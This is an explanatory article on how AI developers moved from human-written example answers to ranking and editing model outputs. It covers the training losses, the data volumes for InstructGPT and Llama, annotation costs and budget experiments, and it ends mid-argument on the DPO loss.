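# Why AI developers moved from writing example answers to ranking and editing model outputs

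## What do people produce when they write, rank or edit an answer?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of using it to answer questions. Later stages, called post-training, train the model to respond to requests. Much of the material for post-training has come from annotators, people whom developers pay to write answers or to compare or correct the model's answers.

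*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT assistant models, explains that post-training is needed because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an encyclopedia-style entry for the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his presidency and stopped. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175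 billion parameters but no such training.

One of Lambert's sample prompts can illustrate all three kinds of annotation. In it, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking.

### Writing an answer

An annotator who writes answers sees the prompt and an empty text box. For the panicking speaker, they might write a short paragraph saying that nerves are normal and suggesting that the speaker rehearse the opening aloud twice this evening, then leave the slides alone. An answer that a person writes for a model to imitate is called a demonstration.

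Annotators often write the prompt as well as the answer. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, includes an example in which an annotator asks for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each, and then writes it. OpenAI's annotators also worked from prompts that customers had submitted. They had to infer what the customer wanted, skip the prompt if the task was too unclear, and consider things the customer had not explicitly asked for, such as truthfulness.

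Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a pretrained model learns to reproduce the given answers word by word. The quantity that training reduces is the negative log-likelihood of the written answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the *y*'s are the *T* tokens that the annotator wrote, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each of those tokens given the prompt and the annotator's earlier tokens. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum, which makes this answer more probable. Lambert points out that developers use the same loss function in pretraining, except that here the prompt's tokens do not count. The model therefore learns to produce answers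 rather than users' questions.

The formula doesn't account for other answers that would have been just as good. If the annotator wrote "rehearse" and the model gave "practise" a higher probability, the loss rises as it would if "practise" were a mistake. A demonstration also contains no examples of what to avoid.

### Choosing between answers

An annotator who compares answers reads two or more complete replies to the same prompt, normally samples from the model under development, and records which is better. Lambert gives two replies to the presentation prompt. The first briskly tells the user that they will be fine and should go through the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second calls the situation stressful, proposes a single practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember, and then recommends rest. The annotator produces only a mark that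 the second reply is better, and writes no text.

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, received one answer from each of two variants of the model, chose the better one, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

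The SFT loss can't use comparisons, because a comparison records which text is better but not how good either one is. Developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons instead. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. To build one, developers generally take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number.

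The bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models, as Lambert recounts in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *r* is the score and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every score would leave every prediction as it was, so a score means nothing except in relation to other scores. The reward model's training then reduces a ranking loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the choice the annotator actually made:

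$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

Suppose that, early in training, the reward model scores the brisk reply at 0.4 and the sympathetic one at 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose the sympathetic reply. If the annotator chooses it, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses the brisk reply, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores towards each other nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever the annotators' choices have in common.

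Meta also used the four-step scale in the reward model's loss, by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the sigmoid. The more strongly the annotator preferred one answer, the larger the margin. With a margin of 1, the pair above would give a loss of 0.69 even though the reward model had scored the preferred answer higher, and training would keep pushing the scores apart.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights using the pairs directly, without a reward model, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n samples *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model or another judge scores highest, without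 changing the weights.

According to Lambert, SFT trains the model token by token towards one specific response, while training on comparisons works on whole responses and teaches the model what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

### Correcting a draft

The third kind of annotator edits a model's draft until it is good enough to send. Given the brisk reply, they might keep the advice to go through the slides and get some sleep, cut the instruction to stop overthinking, and add that most people feel this way the night before a talk. The corrected answer is called an edit, and developers usually store it with the original draft.

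Developers who store both versions can use an edit in two ways. The corrected text can serve as a demonstration, trained with the same SFT loss. The two versions can also serve as a comparison, with the correction as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one, assuming the annotator improved the text. When an annotator prefers the sympathetic reply to the brisk one, the reason could be its tone, its greater length, or its advice about picking one or two points. An edited pair is more specific because most of the wording is the same on both sides, so whatever the annotator objected to must be in the part that changed.

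### How much information each kind carries

Information theory measures content in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most one bit, but a ranking of more answers can carry more. Four answers can be ranked in 24 different orders, which comes to 4.6 bits, and nine answers in 362,880 orders, or about 18.5 bits. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and the ranking carries about half of what 36 separate comparisons could because the pairs overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the annotator's ranking already settles A against C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from one ranking together.

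A choice between two answers conveys less than one bit of information because annotators sometimes pick the worse one. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they all chose independently and with equal reliability (a simplification, since some pairs are much harder than others), each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. A single choice would then convey little more than a third of a bit.

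A written answer can carry far more information than a comparison. The answers in Meta's comparison data averaged 234 tokens, and the Llama 2 vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Each token therefore carries at most 15 bits, and an answer of that length at most about 3,500. The true figure is much lower, because a pretrained model already predicts most of any fluent sentence. The SFT loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, measures in bits how far the answer departs from the model's predictions. If the model gave each of the annotator's tokens a probability of one half, 234 tokens would carry 234 bits, which is still a few hundred times as much as a comparison.

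The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, where a program marks each attempt right or wrong without an annotator. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, notes that training on every token can extract up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size in bits per token, while a right-or-wrong reward yields one bit for an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to the post, this gap had long made the continuing success of reinforcement learning look mysterious.

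Robotics researchers had seen the same imbalance earlier, when they tried to infer from human feedback what a person wants a machine to do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes each comparison as much less informative than a demonstration. But the advantage of demonstrations can shrink as more are collected. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports a ten-step simulation in which an algorithm requested, at each step, whichever type of feedback it expected to be most informative about the person's goals. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the algorithm had little information, but their contribution then levelled off. Comparisons added information more slowly but kept adding it, and became the better choice later. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) proves that, under its model of how people behave, asking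 comparison questions after collecting demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because demonstrations convey the broad outline and comparisons can then refine single aspects.

These results concern robots and simulated people, and more information about a goal doesn't necessarily produce a better chat model. They give a reason to finish with some comparisons, but much less reason to make comparisons the bulk of the work. Touvron and colleagues recall that many of the Llama 2 team initially preferred supervised annotation for its "denser signal" and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable and somewhat obscure. Yet Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and went on to gather more than a million comparisons. The results don't explain why a developer would pay mostly for comparisons if a written answer can carry hundreds of times as much information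 as a choice between two.

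## When did developers move from written answers to rankings, and by how much?

Most of the shift from written answers to rankings happened between 2022 and 2024. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, annotators ranked answers to about 2.6 prompts for every answer they wrote. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every written answer. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on almost no answers written by people. Learning from comparisons is older than these projects, and researchers first developed it for tasks unrelated to writing.

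### Robots, video games and summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from a reward, such as the score in a video game. Many goals have no such score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues replaced the reward with the judgments of people, who didn't need to understand the algorithm. Each judge chose the better of two short segments of the agent's behaviour. As in RLHF today, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained the agent to earn a high score from it. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots.

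The method required people to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions, according to the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Christiano and colleagues kept the figure low by training several reward models at once and showing people the segments those models disagreed on most.

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, which were recordings of people doing the task. They first trained the agent on the recordings, then included them in the comparisons, always ranking a person's attempt above the agent's. OpenAI later used the same order, demonstrations and then comparisons, for InstructGPT. The fixed ranking did not last because it assumes that people do the task better than the model, and Meta found with Llama 2 that this was often untrue of chat answers.

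Ziegler and colleagues applied human comparisons to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They first trained models to continue a piece of text in a positive tone or with vivid physical description, and both tasks needed very little data. For the positive tone, they also tried replacing human judgment with a classifier trained on reviews, but people preferred the text from the model trained on human choices. Summarising news articles and online posts went less well. The models mostly copied text from the source, and the paper calls them "smart copiers".

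In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues continued the work on summaries at OpenAI, asking people to choose between two summaries of the same text. Touvron and colleagues, who later added several public datasets to Meta's own, count 176,625 comparisons from that project. The summaries averaged 35 tokens and the prompts, which contained the text to summarise, averaged 336, so annotators probably spent most of their time reading the source. Meta also counts 13,333 comparisons from WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 model that answered questions with the help of web pages. Those answers averaged 189 tokens.

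### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Ouyang and colleagues took their method from these two summarisation projects and applied it to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. They trained on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 prompts with rankings. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 prompts without human labels.

Annotators wrote 11,295 of the prompts that had demonstrations, whereas customers submitted 26,584 of the prompts that had rankings. At first, customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had to pay people to write both the prompts and the answers. It then trained an early model on demonstrations alone and let customers try it. Those customers wrote instructions themselves, which gave OpenAI prompts on which it later collected rankings.

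There were 2.6 rankings for each demonstration, counting each prompt once. Each ranking contained at least six overlapping pairs, so counting pairs gives at least 199,242 comparisons, or about 16 for each demonstration. The number of demonstrations overstates how much people wrote, because OpenAI made several training examples out of one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. The written answers were also short. Those to annotators' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half of them had 18 or fewer.

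Anthropic published its comparison data in the same year, from the early research behind its assistant Claude. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces the screen that Anthropic's annotators used. They talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale, but for training Anthropic kept only which reply they preferred. Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 comparisons about helpfulness and 43,966 about harmlessness in the data, from conversations that averaged three turns.

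Developers came to treat these early projects as a template. In *frontier model post training*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert gives the rule of thumb he had often repeated, which was 10,000 high-quality written answers and 100,000 comparisons.

### Llama 2

Meta started work on Llama 2 soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Published papers had outlined the method, but Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that his team did not know whether a chat model needed 100,000, a million or ten million annotations, because no company had published such details about ChatGPT or Claude.

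Scialom had an annotation budget "in millions of dollars" and was responsible for delivering a model that could compete with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. He first planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and a smaller number of comparisons. He wanted the comparisons mostly because everyone else was collecting them. Training a model on preferences between its own answers seemed odd to him and not very robust.

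He changed his mind a few weeks into the project, when an evaluation found that the model's answers were usually better than the ones annotators had written. Touvron and colleagues more cautiously called the model's answers "often competitive", but they also concluded that Meta should shift its effort towards comparisons. By then, Meta had seen that the quality of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Its results improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with far fewer from its own annotators. It decided that tens of thousands were enough and stopped at 27,540.

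The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The final three batches contained 45% of the 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta added annotators during the project, and existing ones became faster with practice. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last.

The later batches were harder to judge because, as the model improved, annotators more often faced two good answers. The share of choices they marked as "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and those choices are less useful for training. On Meta's helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs where they had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 55% of the pairs they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Guessing would score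 50%.

Meta kept collecting comparisons because they go out of date. A reward model learns from the answers of one version of the assistant, and its accuracy can fall quickly when a newer version starts to answer differently. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons with its latest models before each of five rounds of training. Data made from the current model's own answers is called on-policy data. Demonstrations don't go out of date in this way because, as Lambert explains, developers apply them directly to a pretrained model, so it doesn't matter which version of the assistant existed when people wrote them. Some of the gap between 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons comes from this need to repeat the work, and isn't evidence that Meta valued one comparison as highly as one demonstration.

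Meta's way of collecting judgments also raised the count. OpenAI's annotators ranked up to nine answers to one prompt, while Meta's chose between two, mainly so that the same number of judgments would cover a wider variety of prompts. It is fairer to compare how many answers annotators read for each answer they wrote. That ratio was between 10 and 23 for InstructGPT and 103 for Llama 2, an increase of between four and ten times. If each ranking and each two-way choice counts as one task, the ratio of judgments to written answers rose about 20 times.

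Nor did Meta's annotators stop writing, since they still had to supply the prompts, in conversations that typically ran to about four turns.

At the end of the project, the reward model was still improving as Meta added comparisons, which gave the company a reason to buy more. A year later, Scialom said the gains had still not levelled off. When a host of the podcast asked how much of the improvement in post-training he credited to RLHF and how much to supervised fine-tuning, he answered "100% to RLHF", but added that a pretrained model needs some examples first. This is the opinion of the person who made the decision, and Meta never bought the 100,000 extra demonstrations that would have allowed a comparison.

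### Llama 3

In 2024, Meta again had a newly pretrained model, Llama 3, that needed examples of good answers before RLHF could begin. Scialom says his team considered paying people to write them, but expected the results to be worse than what Llama 2 could already produce. Instead, they gave the prompts to the final version of Llama 2 and trained Llama 3 on its answers. He said Llama 3's post-training used almost no human-written answers.

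The make-up of Llama 3's SFT data largely supports his account. Much of it paired annotators' prompts with model-written answers. Meta chose these answers by best-of-n, sampling 10 to 30 per prompt, usually from its best current model. It also generated data for particular skills, including more than 2.7 million programming examples. It considered human annotation largely impractical for conversations about very long documents because the reading took so long.

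Scialom's "almost" covers small amounts of data that people curated. In the multilingual part of the SFT data, for example, linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4%, mostly open-ended prompts. Some of the rest came from older language-processing datasets that Meta rewrote as dialogue, so a little human writing also entered indirectly.

His description of the data as purely synthetic output from Llama 2 fits the start of the process better than the whole. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new answers from its latest models. In early experiments, training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the generated programs against tests and trained only on dialogues that passed.

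Annotators still compared answers for Llama 3, and some also edited the one they preferred. About 82% of the comparison data was general English, 7% was programming, 6% was reasoning and tool use, and 5% was in other languages. Meta gave these shares without a total, so outsiders cannot calculate a ratio like the one for Llama 2. Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had marked one answer as "better" or "significantly better," so its annotators made more comparisons than it used.

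| Project | Year | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | – | 176,625 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 2021 | – | 13,333 |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers (at least 199,242 pairs) |
| Anthropic, assistant | 2022 | – | 166,353 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | almost none | total unpublished |

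The InstructGPT figures are numbers of training prompts. The figures for the other OpenAI projects and for Anthropic are Meta's counts of the comparisons alone in the public datasets, so the demonstrations column has dashes.

Other companies were changing their methods at about the same time. In his 2024 post, Lambert cited reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple and concluded that comparisons were now the only human data left in the standard recipe, though his examples vary more than that. Nvidia used a lot of synthetic data in place of human comparisons for its Nemotron 340B model. Apple reported using both human and synthetic data, and replaced demonstrations with model answers only in some subjects.

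### What developers have disclosed since

The most detailed accounts now come from groups that release their models openly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published the whole post-training recipe for its Tülu 3 models in November 2024. The announcement, *Tülu 3*, describes new synthetic instruction datasets, a larger set of comparisons between answers from the models in training, and a stage of reinforcement learning with automatic right-or-wrong rewards, which Ai2 calls verifiable rewards. Ai2 kept the same three stages (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for OLMo 3 in late 2025.

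In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made automatic checking central to its recipe for R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It then used supervised fine-tuning for the next version, but a model had written much of the example answers, including selected ones from R1-Zero.

In 2026, several developers added a training step in which a general model learns from specialist models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this step to MiMo Flash V2, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in January. Xiaomi trained about six specialist models, each for one area, and then a general model to combine them. The general model writes its own answer to a prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek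 V4 in April and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June used the same step with more than ten specialists. Not every laboratory has adopted it. The description of training for Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model from January, goes from SFT to reinforcement learning without mentioning it.

Lambert discussed the effect on human data with Finbarr Timbers, who worked with him on OLMo 3, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. He said that, as far as anyone can tell from open work, developers no longer use many demonstrations for SFT. He thought they probably still used some human comparisons, but guessed that synthetic ones played a much bigger part. He also said that reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers added that DPO had disappeared from nearly all leading recipes after R1, and that developers now included preferences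 as one part of the reward. Both men have built such recipes and read the recent reports closely, but they gave no counts. If they are right, developers have relied less on people's comparisons since about 2025, as they had already done with demonstrations, and more on models and automatic checks.

Nobody can check when or how far the developers of the best-known commercial assistants moved from written answers to rankings. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and model-made comparisons in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model along with its full set of human comparisons and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public collections are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

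Contracts explain some of the secrecy, because annotation companies' default terms often forbid customers from releasing the data they buy. Developers also have less reason to share comparisons than demonstrations, because comparisons are most useful for training the model whose answers were judged. Lambert recalls that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, bought a small set of comparisons to test whether one model's data could improve another, and the attempt failed. Even a published total could overstate how much data a developer used, because buyers expect to discard much of the early batches for poor quality while they and the annotators are still settling the instructions.

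## What does each kind of annotation cost, and how should a fixed budget be split?

A short formula gives the labour cost of one example:

$$\text{cost} = \text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per annotator} \times \text{number of annotators} + \text{review}$$

Review covers checkers' time and the pay for work that the developer rejects. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) used the main part of this formula to price a dataset in which annotators marked each tweet's stance on a claim. The annotators earned $15 an hour and labelled about 82 tweets an hour, and two people labelled each tweet, so one finished label cost about $0.37.

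### Writing one answer or reading two

Llama 2's answers average 234 tokens, or about 175 English words, which is a realistic length for a chat answer. If an annotator composes 20 words a minute, including pauses for thought, and reads 240 words a minute, writing one such answer takes eight and three-quarter minutes and reading two takes just under a minute and a half, so writing takes six times as long. These speeds are round assumptions for illustration, not timings of real annotators.

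Comparisons save less time than this, because an annotator who has read two answers still has to choose one and mark how strongly they prefer it, which might take another minute. Llama 2's annotators also wrote the prompts for both demonstrations and comparisons. The average prompt had 31 tokens, or about 24 words, which adds 1.2 minutes to each task. A demonstration then takes 9.9 minutes and a comparison 3.6, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2.7. If the annotator composed 40 words a minute, it would fall to 1.6.

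The ratio also depends on the task. OpenAI's summaries from 2020 averaged about 26 words, and the source texts about 252. Annotators have to read the source before they can write a summary or compare two. At the same assumed speeds and $15 an hour, the two tasks compare as follows.

| Task | Write one answer | Compare two answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer of 175 words; annotator also writes the prompt | 9.9 min, $2.48 | 3.6 min, $0.91 | 2.7 |
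| Summary of 26 words; annotator first reads the source | 2.4 min, $0.59 | 2.3 min, $0.57 | 1.0 |

Comparing answers saves the most time over writing them when the answers are long and the prompt is short. When answers are brief, the minute spent deciding cancels the saving. Higher pay raises both costs in the same proportion, unless the developer can pay people less to judge than to write.

Developers often pay several people to judge the same pair, because single judgments are unreliable. If three people judged each chat pair, the second and third would not need to write a prompt, but the total would still be almost nine minutes, nearly as long as it takes to write one answer. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives a larger example, in which labelling a simple test item takes at least 45 seconds and creating one takes at least a minute. At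 $15 an hour, a dataset of 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, with almost nine-tenths of that going to labels.

Discarding unreliable labels can more than double the price of the usable ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. The labels cost $40.98 per hundred. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the labels from workers they judged reliable, which raised the cost to $93.33 per hundred usable labels. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per hundred.

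### Published prices

The prices that researchers quote for assistant data mostly come from other kinds of work. The usual figure for a written example, $0.50 to $1.00, goes back to Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who introduced *Dynabench*, a platform for building language tests. They obtained the costs of three datasets from their creators: about $0.50 per item for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and nearly $1.00 for ANLI. For each item, an annotator wrote a sentence that followed from a given text, contradicted it or did neither, and other people checked the result. ANLI's annotators also had to fool a model, and not every attempt succeeded. These prices therefore cover writing and checking about a sentence, which is much less text than an assistant's answer.

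The usual figure for the price of a comparison, $0.67, is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), not a price anyone paid. Lee and colleagues applied Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words an annotator would read to compare two summaries. They noted that the estimate left out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts.

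*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about $1.30 per comparison, based on costs reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For that project, Anthropic hired 324 people to hold conversations with its models and try to provoke harmful replies. At each turn, the annotator saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Their pay came to at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations, or about $1.54 per conversation. Banerjee and colleagues also divided that sum by the roughly 45,000 samples in the public dataset, and chose $1.30 as a cautious estimate.

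This price is for a whole conversation, including the work of writing the annotator's side. Anthropic asked for four turns, and a conversation of that length contains four comparisons, which would cost less than $0.40 each. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineers' time and computing brought the project's total cost to at least ten times what annotators were paid.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) concludes that a written example costs between one and two times as much as a comparison. It bases this on prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison, which it describes as a price Lee and colleagues had paid. Dividing these prices gives a slightly lower range, from 0.75 to 1.5.

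Text length explains much of the difference between the published ratio and the 2.7 in the timing example for chat answers. At $15 an hour, $0.50 to $1.00 buys two to four minutes of work, enough to write 40 to 80 words at the assumed speed. A 175-word answer would cost more than twice the upper figure. The $0.67 pays for a comparison that requires reading a long source text and two short summaries. The two published prices also come from different tasks. Neither the published ratio nor the illustrative one measures what a laboratory pays.

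Laboratories usually buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with an annotation company costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. That would buy about 750,000 comparisons at $0.67 each or 385,000 at $1.30. The buyer hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week, but a team without a working training process may have to keep accepting comparisons it can't yet use. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. He says buying written answers is less rushed.

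Even the larger price ratio doesn't explain why developers moved to comparisons. If a 234-token answer carries 234 bits and a comparison about a third of a bit, as in the earlier illustration, a written answer provides over 200 times as much information per dollar, even at 2.7 times the price. The move didn't save Meta money either. At the illustrative prices, its 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $1.3 million and its 27,540 demonstrations about $68,000. For the same $1.3 million, Meta could have bought another 520,000 written answers. Whether that would have been a better use of the money depends on how much a model gains from the extra answers.

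### How many written answers are enough?

Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a model needs very few example answers. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They assembled 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Some came from question-and-answer forums, and the researchers wrote others by hand. They found that a set this small and clean can be enough for high-quality answers. At the illustrative price, 1,000 answers of Llama 2's length would cost about $2,500.

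The result applies better to style than to skill. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each specialised copy did far better on its task than the LIMA-trained copy. When GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers, although many of them were wrong.

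Specialised examples bring diminishing returns too. Raghavendra and colleagues summarise the 2024 results as a power law, in which each further gain takes a much larger increase in data. If, for illustration, the error rate fell in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.2, halving it would take 32 times as many examples. A developer with 1,000 examples would need 32,000, and another halving would take about a million.

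Diminishing returns on one kind of data make a second kind attractive, even if it costs as much per example. They don't show that the second kind should be comparisons, or how much of the budget should go to them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons under one budget

Raghavendra and colleagues tested different splits of a fixed budget in 2025, with more than 1,000 training runs. They mainly used the pretrained models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and repeated the work on smaller versions. Each run had a budget of up to 20,000 examples and two stages, SFT followed by DPO. They spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget on answers for SFT and the rest on comparisons. At first they assumed an answer and a comparison cost the same, because laboratories seldom disclose what they pay.

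The experiments covered summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference texts, and the other two tasks were scored with standard tests.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending everything on SFT worked best. With larger budgets, the models generally did better as the share of comparisons rose, as long as some SFT remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT (1,250 answers to imitate and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT (15,000 answers and 5,000 comparisons), even though the larger budget had more of both. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced DPO with KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

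The gain was smaller in mathematics, however, where even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. A developer who mainly wants better reasoning therefore has less reason to buy comparisons than one who wants better summaries.

The researchers then dropped the assumption of equal prices. Their own mathematics data, made with GPT-4o, cost $0.0023 per written solution and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2 to 1. They also simulated price ratios of 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 5 on mathematics and instruction following. In most of these cases, buying some SFT data first and then spending more on comparisons worked better. Spending mostly on SFT was better only when the budget was small or a written answer cost much less than a comparison.

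At the illustrative human prices, a developer with $10,000 could buy 1,000 written answers for $2,480 and about 8,260 comparisons with the rest. The written answers would use about a quarter of the budget but make up only 11% of the examples. If a comparison cost as much as a written answer, the remaining money would buy only about 3,000 comparisons.

These results support the direction of the laboratories' shift, but they are limited evidence about human writing. Raghavendra and colleagues hired no annotators and simulated the purchases with existing or newly generated data. Only the summarisation answers, which were Reddit users' own summaries, were written by people. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics solutions, and the helpfulness answers were the highest-rated ones in existing collections. The researchers found that answers for SFT bring diminishing returns whoever wrote them, but they did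 not test whether a better human writer could have delayed the point at which comparisons became more useful.

The comparisons also differed from those laboratories collect. The researchers used offline DPO, with all the pairs fixed before training began, whereas Meta bought new pairs as its model improved. Fresh comparisons might help more, but they would also cost more to organise. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough that training costs hardly mattered. One run on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a processor rented at $1.75 an hour. For a very large model, a developer would have to include computing in the budget.

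### The cold-start problem

Raghavendra and colleagues tried training with comparisons alone, running DPO directly on models that had only been pretrained. The smaller models improved little or not at all. The larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, reserving 1,000, 100 or none of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Starting with SFT on under 10% of the budget raised results on mathematics tests and similar benchmarks by 15 to 20%. The gain for instruction following was more gradual.

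One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than the boots, one pair of heels costs $33, and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The pretrained model answered $200 without showing any working. After 10,000 comparisons and no SFT, the model set up a few equations, then repeated one line over and over and never reached an answer. After 1,000 SFT examples alone, it produced neat steps in the required format but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 comparisons, it reached $104.

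The researchers read 50 answers from each model and found the same pattern. The pretrained model often gave a word or a phrase with no reasoning. Training on comparisons alone led to longer attempts at reasoning but didn't teach the required format. Answers from the model trained this way averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model that had both stages.

The DPO loss helps explain why:

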